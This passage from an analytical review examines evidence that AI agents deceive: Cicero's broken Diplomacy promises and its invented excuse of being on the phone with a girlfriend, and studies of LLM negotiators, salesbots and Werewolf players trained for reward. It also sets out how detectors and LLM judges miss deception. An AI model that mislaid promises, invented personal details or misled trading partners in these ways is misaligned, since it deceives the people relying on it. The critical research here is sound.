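But the design allows other explanations that do not involve a planned lie. The promise was about what Cicero would do if someone invaded, and the planner did not control what Cicero said about later turns. The dialogue model could also have contradicted the plan without the filters catching it. Or the model, having read the conversation with Germany, may have written what people tend to write to someone they are about to attack, which would be deception copied from people. The transcript isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but a record of the intent behind the message to England could at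 least show whether Cicero was planning to attack when it sent it.

In another exchange, Cicero agreed with England to keep troops out of an area between them, then soon proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. As Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. The designers' explanation fits these cases better, since Cicero may have planned to keep each promise when it made it and changed its plan later.

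Even so, the other player continued to rely on a promise that Cicero had abandoned. "It changes its mind" may be accurate, but someone who honestly changes their mind can warn the other person. Cicero's design made it easy to change plans and did little to encourage a warning. One rule made Cicero start a conversation when its plan involved cooperation, but Brown and colleagues describe no matching rule for when it decided to attack. The value filter also tended to remove warnings.

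When Russia asked why Cicero had attacked, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to make gains in Turkey and then betray it. Intents contain only moves, so the planner could not pass its reasons to the dialogue model. The dialogue model probably wrote the kind of excuse that players often give, whether or not it matched the planner's calculation. *AI Deception*, however, treats the reply as Cicero explaining its deception.

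After a ten-minute outage, a player asked Cicero where it had been, and it falsely replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. *AI Deception* suggests that this reply may have helped Cicero by making it seem human, but there is no sign that the planner played a part. Self-play involved no phones or girlfriends, while people chatting during online games mention both. The reply resembles the invented personal details that the researchers had tried to block, and it is the clearest case of copying among the examples.

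Cicero could also mislead players by leaving things out. Goff said in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie* that Cicero "learned on its own" not to volunteer information, but usually answered direct questions honestly. "Learned on its own" gives learning too much credit, since the designers had built a filter to remove messages likely to hurt Cicero's position. Whether such omissions are deceptive depends on the definition, and Diplomacy players don't generally expect rivals to announce their attacks.

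Goff also said that Cicero performed better when it did not lie, even if it told its victims that it was attacking them. If so, honesty may have done little to weaken its play, but Goff gave no figures. Vice quotes him as saying that the language model had to overcome the lying in its training data, and that Cicero learned that lies were a poor strategy. In the published design, however, the researchers dealt with human lies mainly by how they labelled messages. Cicero could not send messages during self-play, so it could not have learned there that lying fails.

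The broad definition in *AI Deception* counts regular patterns of behaviour that create false beliefs as deception. Broken promises can therefore qualify whatever Cicero was planning when it made them, and the designers' claim that it never intended to lie is irrelevant under this definition. But selected examples don't establish a regular pattern, and *AI Deception* does not report how often Cicero misled people or how often people misled each other.

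### Comparing Cicero with people

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured both in 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. The human players knew that they would face a program, but not which opponents it controlled. They entered their planned moves before each round of negotiation. They also marked whether each message they sent was a lie, and which of the messages they received they believed were lies. People and Cicero sent 27,665 messages in total.

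A separate program translated messages into structured descriptions of the moves they mentioned. The researchers counted a broken commitment when a player agreed to a move and then did not order it, and successful persuasion when a player adopted a suggested move that was not in their original plan.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Messages with a broken commitment | Success rate of persuasion attempts |
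|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 6,960 | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 0.6% | 7.0% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Person to a person | 2,276 | 1.5% | 21.1% |

By this measure, people broke commitments to each other about twice as often as Cicero broke commitments to them, and were about twice as successful at persuading each other as Cicero was at persuading them. Yet the players believed that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. In a survey, 45% agreed that the human players had communicated transparently, and 17% said the same of the AI players.

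People also marked a larger share of their messages as lies when writing to Cicero than when writing to other people. They marked 273 messages to Cicero, about 5.3% of those they sent it, and 45 messages to other people, about 2.0%. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these counts as 3.7% and 0.6% of all messages that people sent, which exaggerates the difference because people sent more messages to Cicero.

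The low rate of broken commitments does not refute the examples in *AI Deception*. The detector looks for specific moves and checks only the previous message for context, so it misses false offers of an alliance and would probably miss much of a longer scheme like the one in the North Sea. In a check of 4,792 messages, experts confirmed only 20 of the 39 broken commitments the detector had flagged and found 8 that it had missed. The 19 false alarms amount to 0.4% of the messages, about half the rate of broken commitments reported for Cicero's messages to people.

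Asking senders to label their own lies does not solve the problem either. In a sample of 1,611 human messages, senders marked 75 as lies and experts identified 16, but they agreed on only 3. This is partly because people, like Cicero, change their plans. One player agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as truthful, and then moved into Burgundy. A similar message from Cicero should be judged the same way, whether as an honest change of plan or as deception. If such messages count as deception, people deceive much more often than their own labels suggest.

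### Whether talk won the games

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Its copies filled 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if every seat had been equally likely to win. The number of supply centres is better evidence of its strength. Cicero finished with more centres on average than people did as each of the seven powers. The gap was widest for Austria, where Cicero averaged 7.9 centres and people averaged 1.0. The averages for Italy were nearly equal, at 4.1 and 3.9.

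To find out how much conversation contributed, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran another 180 games between copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could communicate and four could not. The three sent either ordinary messages, only information about moves, or random messages from old games. Sending information about moves instead of random messages gained 0.2 supply centres, a difference well within the margin of error. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 supply centres.

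Co-author Jonathan May said in an article by Lee (2024), in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, "If you pay attention to what it's saying over the game, it's garbage." He added that Cicero repeated things Diplomacy players had said before and that its messages did not reflect its actions. His description fits a model that imitates people, but it goes too far, because experts had found most of Cicero's messages consistent with its plans and the new study detected few broken commitments.

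The 180 games also do not show that talk is useless against people. Copies of Cicero share the same anchor policy and may coordinate well enough without messages. People may need more persuading, and a silent player may make them suspicious. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned games in which Cicero would send people only information about moves, which would be a better test. Still, people lost to Cicero even though they were much better than it was at persuading each other, so strategy is the more likely explanation for most of its wins.

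### Copied promises and rewarded moves

Park told Courthouse News that AI deception generally arises because deceiving turns out to be the best way to perform well in training. This is a poor explanation for Cicero's false statements, because training rewarded the dialogue model only for matching human messages, and self-play had no messages in it. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Cicero became better at deceiving the more it was used, but Brown and colleagues describe the system as already finalised when it entered the league.

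Reward did contribute to the betrayals, but less directly. The dialogue model had learned from people how to make promises, and the planner had learned from self-play how much an attack was worth. Even when both parts worked as intended, Cicero could break a promise if the planner's estimate changed after the promise was made. This comes closest to the selection account, since people supplied the words and expected reward determined whether Cicero kept to them. But the selection happened during the game, and no training step made promises more likely because Cicero had benefited from breaking them.

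It is harder to tell whether the attacks themselves came from imitation or reward. The planner's networks started by imitating human moves and stayed close to them, so they may have learned from people when to turn on an ally. But the contract-breaking agents that Kramár and colleagues tuned also found it profitable to betray others late in the game, so reward could have led to the same behaviour without a human example. We can't tell from Cicero whether it did.

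Researchers could test why Cicero breaks promises by raising the *λ* it uses for its own orders and leaving the dialogue model unchanged. If broken promises became much rarer, the main cause would be the planner's freedom to change course. Otherwise, the main cause would be the dialogue model, which learned from people to make promises about later turns.

*Should I Trust You?* also uses Cicero's value estimates to flag other players' proposals that are likely to be deceptive. The network that produces these estimates has never processed a message, but it can help identify when a lie would benefit the player who tells it. In Cicero, the estimates affected the wording of messages only through the choice of intents and a filter that discarded three messages out of eight.

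## Self-play with pretrained language models

Cicero's dialogue model was pretrained on a large amount of internet text, as are the language models that researchers now train to negotiate. The Taikun trader, by contrast, had no human dialogue to copy, so its use of the announcements came from its reward and its designers. A pretrained language model may not have been trained on any transcripts of the item-division game, but its training text includes advice on haggling, novels about swindlers and many online arguments. If such a model learns to mislead its partner in self-play, it may be drawing on these human examples, even if the experiment used no task transcripts.

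Pretraining also determines what a model tries first. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had several models invent questions without any examples. The questions differed markedly in what they covered, which Yu and colleagues attribute to differences in pretraining. Although the experiment was not about bargaining, a negotiator in self-play also begins with the habits it already has, and these produce the first messages that reward can strengthen.

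The word "self-play" has a second meaning in this field. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses "self-play fine-tuning", in which a model learns to favour expert answers over answers from its own earlier version. The model doesn't hold a conversation or receive a score for an outcome, so this is imitation learning in the terms used here.

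### Ten rounds of the item-division game

Liao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the rules of the game but no sample conversations. Two copies played 500 games, each recorded from both players' sides, for a total of 1,000 records. The researchers kept the records with above-average scores, trained the model to imitate them, and repeated the process up to ten times. Each update is imitation, but selecting the records by score makes the procedure a simple form of reinforcement learning.

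They used three versions of the scoring described earlier, in which the players are self-interested (*w* = 0), cooperative (*w* = 1) or opposed (*w* = −1). Crowd workers, who earned 20 cents a point, played 1,175 games against the self-interested and cooperative models.

| Payoff | Partner | Average score | Agreement | Pareto-optimal outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | Copy | 0.4 → 5.8 | 6.8% → 96.4% | 2.2% → 46.0% |
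| Self-interested | Person | 0.8 → 4.9 | 13.3% → 76.5% | 8.9% → 49.0% |
| Cooperative | Copy | 0.7 → 12.1 | 6.8% → 91.0% | 5.8% → 89.6% |
| Cooperative | Person | 4.6 → 11.6 | 32.7% → 64.0% | 16.3% → 38.0% |

The cooperative score of 11.6 with people is a peak from before the tenth round, while the percentages describe the model after it.

With opposed payoffs, the models learned to reach agreements with their copies but routinely failed to reach them with people, and they did not improve against GPT-4. Self-play has a theoretical guarantee only in this version of the game, and only for particular algorithms, which do not include the ten rounds of filtering and imitation used to train these models.

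Scores improved almost entirely because the model reached agreement more often. Before self-play training, GPT-3.5 often invented items or lost track of its own values, and few of its games ended in a deal. The average score was only 0.4, so any record with even one point passed the first filter. That filter therefore selected for reaching a deal, however poor. Once most games ended in agreement, the deal also had to be good for the record to pass.

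Dividing the average scores in games with people by the agreement rates gives about 6.0 points per deal before training and 6.4 after. Liao and colleagues make the same point with correlations. In games with people, the correlation between rounds of training and score was 0.29, but it dropped to −0.04 when they left out games without a valid agreement. They conclude that the models learned to follow the rules and stop inventing things, but did not learn better tactics.

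By coincidence, the 2017 imitation bot also reached agreement in 76.5% of its negotiations with people, and averaged 4.7 points. After ten rounds of self-play, GPT-3.5 therefore performed about as well as a tiny network trained by imitation seven years earlier, although the crowd workers and their pay were different.

Liao and colleagues also started some self-interested runs from examples. One began with 300 of the human games from 2017 that had earned points, and another with a similar amount of dialogue generated by GPT-4.

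| Stage | Human examples: score with copy / person | GPT-4 examples: score with copy / person |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 5.3 / 4.8 | 5.5 / 4.2 |
| One round of self-play | 6.0 / 5.3 | 5.5 / 4.7 |
| Two rounds | 6.2 / 5.7 | 5.8 / 5.8 |
| Three rounds | 6.1 / 5.5 | 5.6 / 3.6 |

Imitating 300 human games improved scores against people about as much as ten rounds of self-play without those games. Self-play after imitation added up to about a point, but the gains stopped after two rounds. The score in the last column fell from 5.8 to 3.6 while the score against the copy hardly changed, so results from practising with a copy can be misleading.

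### A fall in untrue messages

To see whether the models became less truthful, Liao and colleagues used GPT-4 to check self-play messages and proposals for false claims about an item's value to the player, impossible divisions, and proposals that contradicted what the players had agreed. The share of messages with any of these faults fell from 27% to 6% in self-interested games and from 24% to 4% in cooperative ones. When the researchers labelled 100 messages themselves, GPT-4's labels matched theirs on 92.

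Liao and colleagues contrast this decrease with the 2017 work, which they say found that self-play increased lying. But the 2017 paper gave no rate of lying, so there is no measured increase to compare.

The new figures don't isolate lying either. A cooperative player gains nothing by misstating a value, yet before training the fault rate was almost as high in cooperative games as in self-interested ones. So most of the original 27% was probably confusion, which would decline as the models learned to complete games, whether or not they became more honest. The check would also miss feigned interest, because a player can ask for a worthless book without making a false claim, proposing an impossible division or contradicting an agreement.

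The result weakens the idea that rewarding a model for its own points soon leads to frequent lies. After ten rounds, GPT-4 found faults of any kind in only 6% of messages. The cooperative models were more open and often stated their exact values, as cheap-talk theory predicts when both sides want the same thing. Their conversations grew longer, while those of the self-interested models grew shorter and used fewer distinct words.

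### Measuring what the listener believes

The listener-based measure that Abdulhai and colleagues proposed, belief misalignment, compares the listener's beliefs with the facts before and after the conversation:

*R* = (1/*n*) × (‖*φ* − *b*ₙ‖₁ − ‖*φ* − *b*₀‖₁)

*φ* is a list of statements, each marked 1 if true and 0 if false. The listener's beliefs, expressed as probabilities, are *b*₀ at the start and *b*ₙ after the speaker's *n* messages. The double bars mean adding up the differences between the listener's beliefs and *φ*. A positive *R* means the conversation left the listener further from the truth.

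Suppose a buyer starts out 50% sure of each of five claims about a house, so the buyer's beliefs are a total distance of 2.5 from the truth. After four messages from the seller, the buyer is 90% sure of a garage and a large kitchen, neither of which exists, and 90% sure of a garden that does exist. The other two beliefs are unchanged. The distance is now 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.9, so *R* is the increase of 0.4 divided by the four messages, or 0.1.

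True statements can offset lies in this measure. If the large kitchen were real, the distance would fall to 2.1 and *R* to −0.1. The seller would then count as informative overall, even though the buyer might visit only because of the imaginary garage. Not mentioning the missing garage would leave the score unchanged unless the buyer drew a conclusion from the omission.

The human ratings of deceptiveness mentioned earlier correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment, at 0.74 with a measure of how far the listener's beliefs moved in any direction, and at 0.61 with a count of false statements. With only 60 conversations, the difference between the first two correlations is too small to show reliably which of the two measures tracks the ratings better.

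Abdulhai and colleagues used the measure to compare base models with instruction-tuned versions, which developers have trained further to follow requests and behave as assistants. The models had to persuade someone to view a house, follow nutrition advice or donate to charity, or play the item-division game. No model was instructed to deceive. The published scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so they are not percentages of false messages.

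| Task | Llama 8B: base → instruction-tuned | Llama 70B: base → instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| House viewing | 0.37 → 0.49 | 0.20 → 0.67 |
| Nutrition | 0.44 → 0.13 | 0.52 → 0.33 |
| Charity | 0.66 → 0.50 | 0.60 → 0.52 |
| Item division | 0.33 → 0.16 | 0.31 → 0.31 |

Abdulhai and colleagues write that instruction tuning often makes models more deceptive in strategic tasks, and name the house and item-division tasks. Their figures for these models support this only for the house task. In the item-division task, the score halved for the smaller model and stayed the same for the larger one. They give the larger model's house score as 0.52 in one passage, but the 235% increase they report matches the 0.67 in the table.

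The house-selling result may simply reflect the instruction-tuned model's greater skill at selling. The paper suggests that the base model could not fully engage in the strategic side of the task, which would have given it less influence over the buyer's beliefs. Either way, instruction tuning rewards many things besides selling houses, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of pursuing a goal.

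### Training a house seller

In a second experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues varied the reward directly. They trained the 8B base model on 9,700 pairs of house-selling dialogues and tested it on another 2,400. In the table, KTO and PPO are reinforcement learning algorithms, and the figures after the ± signs are standard deviations.

| Version of the 8B model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
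| Base | 0.52 ± 0.21 | 0.42 ± 0.09 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.53 ± 0.21 | 0.49 ± 0.15 |
| Imitation of filtered examples | 0.52 ± 0.15 | 0.25 ± 0.22 |
| KTO, task reward only | 0.40 ± 0.26 | 0.44 ± 0.22 |
| KTO, task reward and deception penalty | 0.41 ± 0.26 | 0.29 ± 0.20 |
| PPO, deception penalty | 0.40 ± 0.26 | 0.11 ± 0.21 |

After training for task reward alone, the model's task reward was 0.40, down from 0.52, and its belief misalignment was 0.44, close to the base model's 0.42. Because the model didn't get better at selling, the result doesn't show whether learning to sell makes a model more deceptive.

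The deception penalty had a much clearer effect. With PPO, it cut belief misalignment to 0.11, which Abdulhai and colleagues describe as a 77.6% reduction from the instruction-tuned model's 0.49. They ran PPO on the base model, though, and the reduction from that model is 74%. The penalty probably did not cause the drop in task reward, since task reward fell just as much in the run without it.

The standard deviations are large, so individual conversations varied widely around these averages. A language model estimated the buyer's beliefs both during training and in the final test, so the seller may have learned partly to satisfy that judge. Yu and colleagues tested nine such judges on 150 examples designed to expose biases towards length, formatting or tone. The judges' average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54% without a scoring guide and from 64% to 84% with one.

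Asking for honesty was not a substitute for training. The 70B instruction-tuned model scored 0.75 when told to be truthful and 0.67 without that instruction. This could mean that the instruction failed or that the measure is unreliable for this model.

### Training for profit

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), from the University of Edinburgh, is the most direct test of whether reward reduces honesty. In it, language models haggle over groceries. The buyer has a private maximum price and the seller a private minimum, and the gap between these limits is the gain they can share. In each round, both send a message and name a price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. If they never trade, both earn nothing.

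The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to capture as much of this gap as possible. The reward had no term for honesty, and a penalty discouraged large departures from the model's original behaviour. GPT-5.2, which was given both limits, then read each conversation and rated how honest the trained side had been about its own limit. On the scale, 0 means outright lies, 1 misleading but technically true statements, 2 withholding information, 3 transparency, and 4 helpfulness even against the speaker's own interest.

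In the main tests, the trained side knew both limits and its untrained partner knew only its own. The trained buyer lowered the average price by 0.45 of the gap, and its honesty rating fell by 0.35. The trained seller raised the price by 0.35 or 0.47 of the gap, depending on the algorithm, and its rating fell by up to 0.72. With the larger increase, the average price was above the buyer's maximum, so the untrained buyer typically lost money by trading.

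The direction of this result is fairly robust. Honesty also fell at three higher price levels that the models had not trained on, and a second judge from a different company agreed. The size of the drop, 0.72, is harder to interpret, because it might mean that sellers lied more or that sellers who had been open now kept quiet. The only human check covered 20 conversations, and one of the researchers annotated them.

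Miceli-Barone and colleagues repeated some tests without messages to find out how much the words mattered. The trained buyer's effect on the price fell from 0.217 of the gap to 0.012, so the effect had depended on what the buyer wrote. The trained seller still got higher prices but closed only 2.5% of its deals, down from 63%. It had learned to make extreme demands, and the messages apparently helped to get them accepted.

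They also trained a single model to play both sides against itself. This self-play favoured sellers and led to fewer deals, which reduced total gains by up to 0.14 of the gap. When neither side knew the other's limit, the seller's honesty rating fell by 0.24 or 0.43, and the buyer became slightly more trusting. Cheap-talk theory would instead predict that a buyer who keeps meeting misleading sellers learns to discount what they say.

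One printed example makes the honesty ratings harder to interpret. The model writes nearly the same bland pleasantries before and after self-play training, but its offers become much more extreme. A judge who sees friendly words next to an extreme price may give a lower honesty rating even if the words haven't changed. Hiding the offers while the judge rates the messages would help.

Rewarding a model for profit doesn't always make it a tougher bargainer. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues first trained Qwen3 models to imitate negotiations by a stronger model, then used reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. When the 8B model was the buyer facing GPT-4.1, its share of the available gain rose from 22.4% to 40.8% after imitation, then fell to 20.4% after reinforcement learning. When the 14B model was the seller,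 its deal rate fell from 97.3% to 49.3% after imitation, then rose to 99.0% after reinforcement learning.

Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward. Models earned nothing for the outcome if they walked away and something for any profitable deal, so they learned to close deals. Up to 1.5 of the 2.5 available points also came from issuing valid commands and making consistent offers. The Edinburgh study also gave no reward for a failed negotiation, but its models practised against untrained Qwen3-8B, which was probably easier to win concessions from than GPT-4.1. The Yale study did not measure honesty, so it is unknown whether its models lied less as they became softer.

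*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), which includes customer-service cases such as a refund dispute, provides more direct counterevidence. Online reward training produced no statistically clear change in behaviour after 50 steps. The deception rate was 21% before training, 23–25% after training on examples that favoured the business, and 17–18% after training on examples that favoured honesty. Because the run was short and these differences are small, the study is better evidence against a rapid collapse of honesty than against a gradual decline.

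### Sales pitches and Werewolf

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over a simulated audience. The models wrote product pitches, election statements or social media posts, and 20 simulated people chose between two versions of each. One training method taught the model to imitate the version the majority preferred. A second method also taught it to predict what the audience thought. The model sends only a single message, so the audience can't question a claim or walk away, as a negotiating partner could.

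The absolute rates are low, though much of the attention has gone to the relative increases. Misrepresentation in product pitches rose from 0.91% to as much as 1.43% for Qwen and from 2.28% to as much as 2.60% for Llama. Across the 1,024 products tested, that is about five more misleading pitches for Qwen and three for Llama. The clearest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, while Llama's rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

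The abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales accompanied a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training runs. The Llama run that gained 6.3 points in sales had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation, and the run with the 14.0% rise gained 5.9 points. Qwen's largest rise in misrepresentation came with a sales gain of only 0.08 points, so the false claims do not seem to have made that model more persuasive.

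People preferred pitches from one of the trained Llama models to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. But El and Zou did not test whether the few misleading pitches were the ones that won. One trained pitch describes a watch case as silicone, although the product description doesn't name the material. Audiences may reward specific details whether or not they are true. If so, the model would make things up more often even if no particular falsehood helped it win.

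Social-deduction games make deception part of the task. In Werewolf, a few players secretly belong to the werewolf team and try to keep the villagers from voting them out. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had one copy of Qwen3-4B play every role and rewarded the roles on the winning side. With the trained model, the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%.

Jiang and colleagues describe the resulting skills as emerging without human supervision, but their model first imitated games by human experts, which gave it direct examples of werewolves posing as villagers. In their results, 59% of werewolves who survived to the end had concealed their identity, compared with 35% of those eliminated earlier. This suggests that concealment helps werewolves survive, but it doesn't show that reward made concealment more common, because these figures aren't a comparison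 of the model before and after training.

Training with the same method on conversations in which two characters have conflicting goals made the model better at seeking compromise and showing empathy. GPT-5 supplied the reward, and it scored relationships and respect for social rules as well as goal completion. The model was therefore learning to be considerate partly because it was rewarded for it, so the result doesn't show that competition alone can teach cooperation.

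### Studies that only prompt

Several large studies have models negotiate without further training. These studies can show how models already behave, but any tactic they observe comes from earlier training or the prompt.

The Yale study is best known for its tournament of 15,000 negotiations, which was separate from its training runs. Five commercial and open models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, traded goods with one another. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its minimum price, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded quickly, capturing 77.0% of the available gain and closing 95.6% of possible deals. Every model's prompt recommended aggressive opening offers and gradual concessions, so o3 did not discover this approach itself.

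An article from MIT Sloan describes an even larger competition of over 180,000 negotiations between agents with human-written prompts. The agents followed some classic principles of human negotiation and also used tactics specific to bargaining between machines, some of which entrants may have devised.

In the half of the Edinburgh study without training, five models received average honesty ratings between 1.0 and 1.3 when they knew both sides' price limits and their partner didn't. In one example, a seller with a minimum of $1.29 offers rice at $1.95 and calls this a fair price. Despite the misleading talk, the uninformed side usually got the larger share, apparently because it opened with more extreme offers and the informed side settled too easily.

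Lying may still help a negotiator slightly. In *PieArena* (2026), another comparison of negotiating models, telling one more lie per message than the opponent was associated with a share of the deal about 3.2 percentage points larger, while having a better reputation than the opponent was associated with a smaller share. These are correlations, and they cover only negotiations that ended in a mutually beneficial deal, so they leave out any that failed because someone noticed a lie.

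Asking models to pursue a goal can also make them more honest. In the item-division game, Abdulhai and colleagues found that telling models to maximise their score markedly reduced belief misalignment. Telling them to deceive raised it by more than 0.6 for the two most responsive models. The models could therefore mislead before any reward training on the game, even though asking them to maximise their score did not lead them to do so.

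### New tactics or familiar ones

One view is that reward training draws out tactics that a model already has. The best evidence comes from prompting, where models without this training slightly misrepresent their limits and can mislead much more when asked to. The gains in the item-division game also fit this view. GPT-3.5 improved greatly within ten rounds, and 300 human games were enough to produce similar results. That is very little practice for inventing a way of bargaining, but it may be enough for a model to learn which of its existing habits finish a game. Liao and colleagues suggest that self-play may elicit abilities that are not directly present in the self-play data.

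The training methods also limit how quickly a rare tactic can spread. If a filter keeps half of the conversations, it can at most double a tactic's share of the training examples. Ten rounds could multiply that share by up to 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, so a tactic can go from very rare to common without the model producing any new tactics.

El and Zou's simpler method has a similar limit. It keeps one of two candidates, so selection alone could at most have doubled Qwen's rate of social media disinformation, from 1.66% to 3.32%. The rate rose to 3.97%, but the excess is only about seven posts in 1,024, which could easily be chance. If the excess is real, the model learned something more general than which posts to repeat, such as a tendency to add dramatic detail.

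Most of the evidence for new tactics comes from the models trained for profit. The Edinburgh model learned to push prices down as a buyer and up as a seller, and it did the same with much more expensive goods, so it must have learned more than a few successful phrases. Performance also improved considerably in the Werewolf study, where players need to coordinate their deception. But neither study checked whether the model occasionally made the same moves before training. Part of the change in the Edinburgh model was that it made more extreme offers, which hardly requires a new tactic.

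As a first check that needs little compute, researchers could place the model from before reward training in the positions where the trained model misled its partner and generate 10,000 continuations from each. If the tactic appears in some of them, reward training only had to make it more common. If it never appears, its true rate is probably below about 0.03%. The check should cover whole sequences of messages, as a count in human data should.

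A tactic that never appears in the pretraining text might still come from pretraining indirectly. A model that has learned what a bluff is from human text could bluff in a game that no person has ever played. To test this, researchers would need to change the pretraining itself. They could train two small models from scratch, one on ordinary text and one on text without descriptions or examples of deceptive bargaining, then give both the same reward training against the same trusting partner. The table shows how often the models would be expected to mislead under each view.

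| View | Ordinary text: before → after reward | Filtered text: before → after reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward draws out pretrained tactics | Occasionally → often | Almost never → almost never |
| Reward can teach new tactics | Occasionally → often | Almost never → often, perhaps after more practice |

Filtering out deception would be difficult because it appears throughout fiction, history and news. Removing all of it could leave a model that understands people poorly and therefore negotiates badly. The researchers would need to confirm that both models do equally well in a cooperative version of the game, where misleading the partner earns nothing. They would also need to give both models the same practice partner, equally trusting in each case. Otherwise, the model trained on filtered text might fail to deceive only because its partner had never learned to trust what it is told.
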